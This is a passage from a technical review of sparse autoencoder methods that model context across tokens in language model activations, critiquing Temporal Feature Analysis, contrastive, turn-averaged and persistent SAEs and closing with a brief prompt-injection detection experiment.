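Only TopK forces every token to use the same number of features. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of 120 active features per token could use 100 on early tokens and 140 on late ones. Its prior is not strictly independent across tokens, because a token that uses more features leaves fewer for the rest of the batch, but this effect is negligible in large batches. For Gemma on web text, Lubana and colleagues plot the number of active features in a BatchTopK SAE and in their own method's novel code on an axis from about 160 to 260, a range wide enough to allow a large change along the text.

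A flexible budget may still fail on the densest activations. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights in the batch, so it in effect applies one cutoff to all tokens. If an activation of length 1 consists of 100 perpendicular features in equal amounts, each has a weight of 0.1. With 144 features, each weight falls to 0.083. A cutoff of 0.09 would keep every feature of the sparser activation and none of the denser one. Real weights are less uniform, but spreading the same energy over more features still pushes more of them below a fixed cutoff.

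### When nearby activations switch features

Another proposition in the preprint covers SAEs whose budget is too small. It assumes that the activations lie on a smooth manifold with local dimension m near x, and that the SAE may use K features. If K is at most m and the reconstruction error is low, then some neighbourhood of x contains two points with different sets of active features. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

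The proof is by contradiction. If every point in the neighbourhood had the same K active features, all the reconstructions would lie in a flat region of at most K dimensions. An m-dimensional patch of activations doesn't fit into such a region if m is larger than K, so the reconstruction error would be high, which contradicts the assumption that it is low.

The proof requires K < m, and the claim can be false when K = m. For example, two features can perfectly reconstruct a flat two-dimensional patch without switching. The appendix states the claim only for K < m, but the main text also includes K = m.

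A larger problem is that a fixed set of features can achieve "low error" on a small patch while ignoring several of its dimensions, because all the points in the patch are close together. Suppose activations of length 1 fill a flat 20-dimensional ball of radius r evenly, and an SAE covers only 10 of its dimensions. The other 10 contribute an error of 10r²/22. For r = 0.1 this is 0.0045, far below the normalised error of about 0.14 that the best ordinary SAEs reach on web text. The error from the missing dimensions would reach 0.14 only at a radius of about 0.55. The proposition therefore allows all the activations in a fairly large region to share one set of features. It also guarantees only that the set changes somewhere, and that change could be as small as replacing one feature out of fifty. Lubana and colleagues suggest a larger change, in which nearby points may get codes with no features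 in common.

An SAE can also switch features for reasons other than a small budget. A circle around the origin has a local dimension of 1, but two directions with positive weights cover less than half of it. An SAE without a constant term must therefore switch features to reconstruct the whole circle, even with a budget of 2.

It is unclear whether real SAEs meet the condition on K. Nearest-neighbour estimates for language models mostly peak between about 14 and 30. A budget of 20, as in Luo and colleagues' SAEs, could be above or below the true dimension, while a budget of 160 would be several times the estimates. Those estimates may be too low, though, and the U-statistic cannot resolve the question because it does not measure local dimension.

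The proposition could still lead to a useful measurement. If a cluster of similar activations curves through many linear directions, a small fixed set of features cannot reconstruct it well, whatever its manifold dimension. Researchers could count the directions needed to reconstruct such clusters with the SAE's usual error, then check whether that number exceeds the SAE's feature budget more often late in a text. In the ICLR version, Lubana and colleagues drop the proposition from the main text but still argue that a fixed budget can make SAEs miss temporal structure.

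### Reconstruction error by position

If later activations exceed what an SAE can represent, its error should rise as the text goes on. Lubana and colleagues report in the abstract of a 2025 workshop version of their paper that reconstruction and concept recovery both get worse over time, though the abstract contains no numbers.

Earlier work found the same trend in reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggests that their activations contain more features. The activation at the first position usually has more than ten times the norm of the others and is very easy to reconstruct, so comparisons should exclude it. *Gemma Scope* finds that, in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, the error of SAEs trained on the full activations rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly until it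 levels off.

The ICLR appendix also plots error by position. For Gemma on web text, the error axis for a BatchTopK SAE and Temporal Feature Analysis runs from 0.02 to 0.14, and both methods have an average error of 0.139. If these are the same trained models, most positions must have errors near the top of the axis, and only a small minority can have low ones. This fits *Gemma Scope*, where error rises most steeply at the very start.

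Repeated contexts in the training data could explain a steep early rise in SAE error more simply than accumulating concepts. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) shows that SAEs reconstruct activations from common n-grams (short runs of tokens) with less error and fewer active features. At the second or third position, the whole context is a short n-gram, so exactly the same activation may have appeared many times in training. By position 50, almost every context is new. This change would make the error rise quickly and then level off, even if every activation contained the same number of concepts. It is a weaker explanation for the slow rise that continues afterwards.

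The two explanations imply different ways to reduce the error. If late activations contain too many concepts for the budget, allowing more active features should reduce the error more on late tokens than on early ones. If late activations are simply more varied, a larger dictionary should help, even with the same number of active features. Training SAEs with several budgets and dictionary sizes and comparing their errors by token position would distinguish the two explanations.

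It is also unclear whether a higher error late in the text means that the SAE loses information the model uses. *Gemma Scope* also measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Predictions seem to worsen slightly less for the first few tokens, but the measurements are too noisy to show much about the effect of position.

### Stories, slow signals and graphs

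Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructs activations about as well as the best ordinary SAEs, so the case for using it depends on whether its codes represent context more clearly. Lubana and colleagues test this in several ways.

For the event test, they had GPT-5 write 50 stories with abrupt changes and label where each event begins and ends. In one example, a girl looking at the stars opens a laptop, and the story turns into Python code. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean code, then compared the codes of tokens within an event and across events. The predicted code had much higher similarity within events than the ordinary SAE codes did. The values in the ICLR version are 0.56 within events and −0.04 across them, compared with 0.13 and 0.02 for TopK. (The column labels assign the 0.56 to the novel part, contrary to the text, so they are probably swapped.)

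This comparison lacks a control for distance. If two neighbouring events are each 30 tokens long, two random tokens are about 10 tokens apart on average when they come from the same event and 30 apart when they come from different events. Any code that changes slowly would therefore score well, even if its changes were unrelated to the event boundaries. Comparing pairs at equal distances would show whether the predicted code changes more across a boundary than within an event.

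In another test, Lubana and colleagues separated slow from fast changes in activations on short stories. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different lengths, and counted waves longer than about 20 tokens as slow. The slow part held roughly half of the signal. They then compared each part with the codes using centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

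| | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Novel code | Predicted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The predicted code clearly matches the slow part, but its design makes this likely, since it blends many earlier codes and blending smooths out fast changes. The ordinary codes fall between the predicted and novel codes, as expected of a single code that has to represent both parts. They match the fast part more closely, but they also match the slow part to some extent. It would be fairer to compare the ordinary codes with the sum of the predicted and novel codes, or to compare a running average of the ordinary codes with the predicted code. Lubana and colleagues report neither comparison.

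The same problem affects their test on garden path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. They compared the codes of the subject, verb and object with those in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predicted codes hardly changed, which they take as a sign that this code captures the structure a reader needs. But a code that responds weakly to individual words would also change little when "old" becomes "sailors". And since the model processes text from left to right, its activation at "man" cannot reflect the later words "the boat", which show that "man" is a verb.

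The graph test comes closer to showing that the model uses the information. Lubana and colleagues placed nine common words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a list of words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The layout is arbitrary, so the model can learn it only from the list. After enough steps, the model's activations form a recognisable grid when projected onto two directions. The predicted code shows this grid clearly, but the ordinary SAE codes show it only in part.

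The next experiment tested whether editing the last token's representation to resemble another word's would make the model predict that word's neighbours. Editing the predicted code worked for four of the nine words, and editing the novel code also worked for two of those four. Editing the ordinary SAE codes worked for none. This is a modest result, but it is better evidence than similarity scores because the edits changed the model's behaviour. It supports the claim that separating contextual content makes it easier to manipulate. It does not show that the independent prior caused ordinary SAEs to fail, because the two methods also differ in architecture and in how many directions their codes may use.

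### Contrastive SAEs

Other researchers have built SAEs that use several tokens without relying on either measure. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) starts from an assumption drawn from linguistics, that meaning stays stable over neighbouring tokens while grammar and word choice change quickly. Its method is also called "Temporal SAE" but works differently from Temporal Feature Analysis.

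They reserve 20 percent of the dictionary for high-level features and require these to reconstruct as much of the activation as they can. The remaining features help to fill in what is missing. A contrastive loss then rewards the high-level codes of adjacent tokens for being similar. For N pairs of adjacent tokens, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the current code of pair i and the previous code of pair j. One half of the loss is the average over i of

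−log [ exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ],

and the other half swaps the roles of the current and previous tokens. The loss is small when each code resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles codes from other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the SAE could satisfy the loss by giving every token the same high-level code.

Bhalla and colleagues tested their method on exam questions with Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia, the high-level codes clustered by subject and by question, and the low-level codes by part of speech. A Matryoshka SAE, which divides its dictionary in the same way but has no contrastive loss, mainly captured part of speech, so the contrastive loss probably produced the difference. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, the contrastive SAE reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less well than the other SAEs, explaining 70 percent of the variance, compared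 with 72 percent for the Matryoshka SAE and 73 percent for BatchTopK.

These results support the weaker form of the diagnosis. The activations contain contextual content, many codes reconstruct them almost equally well, and ordinary training does not favour the codes that keep this content together. The results do not support the claim about growing dimension, because the contrastive SAE uses 20 features on average, the same as the SAEs it outperforms.

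The size of the benefit is in dispute. In Luo and colleagues' test on exam questions, the high-level features separated subjects only to a limited extent. In Pythia, they changed less smoothly from token to token than the low-level features did, though in Gemma they changed more smoothly. Luo and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results at least show that assigning features to a high-level group does not guarantee that they behave as intended. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on chunks of text, also uses the contrastive SAE as a baseline.

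### Turn-averaged SAEs

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average of the activations over one turn of a conversation, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant. Averaging largely cancels details that vary from token to token and preserves content that runs through the message.

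Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with an average budget of 128 features. In one of their examples, a message gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the answer is 88. On this message, the turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the token-level SAE had features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake. They chose such examples by hand for their contrast, but a language-model judge also found that turn-averaged features described messages more completely.

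They also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and the full set must reconstruct each token. The table gives the normalised error, where lower is better.

| | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged SAE | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level SAE | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested SAE | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The nested SAE represents the averages far better than the token-level SAE and is almost as good on single tokens. Part of the gap on averages arises because the token-level SAE had never received an average as input. Averaging its single-token reconstructions over a turn would be a fairer test, since errors that differ between tokens would partly cancel.

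Turn-averaged SAEs complicate the diagnosis because their training objective still treats inputs as independent. Changing the reconstruction target was enough to produce more contextual features. This suggests that ordinary SAEs favour local features partly because much of each activation concerns the current token and what comes next, so features for those details reduce the error most. Lubana and colleagues could reply that giving a whole turn one code is itself a strong assumption of dependence between its tokens. Both descriptions fit the method, and the results do not favour either.

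Der and colleagues also question the assumption behind the contrastive loss. They observe that concept features are often active at scattered positions in a text rather than on adjacent tokens. Averaging can capture such a concept, but rewarding similarity between adjacent tokens may not.

### Learned persistence

The Persistent SAEs of Luo and colleagues test the independence assumption more directly, because training sets the length of each feature's memory. Most features ended up with short memories, and reconstruction did not improve. Treating tokens separately therefore seems adequate for reconstructing activations with most features, though a minority benefit from a longer memory.

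That minority can help detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Luo and colleagues took records of agents that had read a text containing either harmless content or an injection. They ran the records through Gemma-2-2B and trained a simple classifier to detect the injection from the features at the end of that text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. With ordinary SAE features, its accuracy fell towards chance, while the 1 percent of features with the longest memories retained a clearer signal.

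Some of this retention comes from the running average, which carries earlier activity forward by design. The same features may also become active again because the model's later activations still contain traces of the injection. Applying a running average to an ordinary SAE's codes and repeating the test would show how much of the benefit requires training the features and their memories together.
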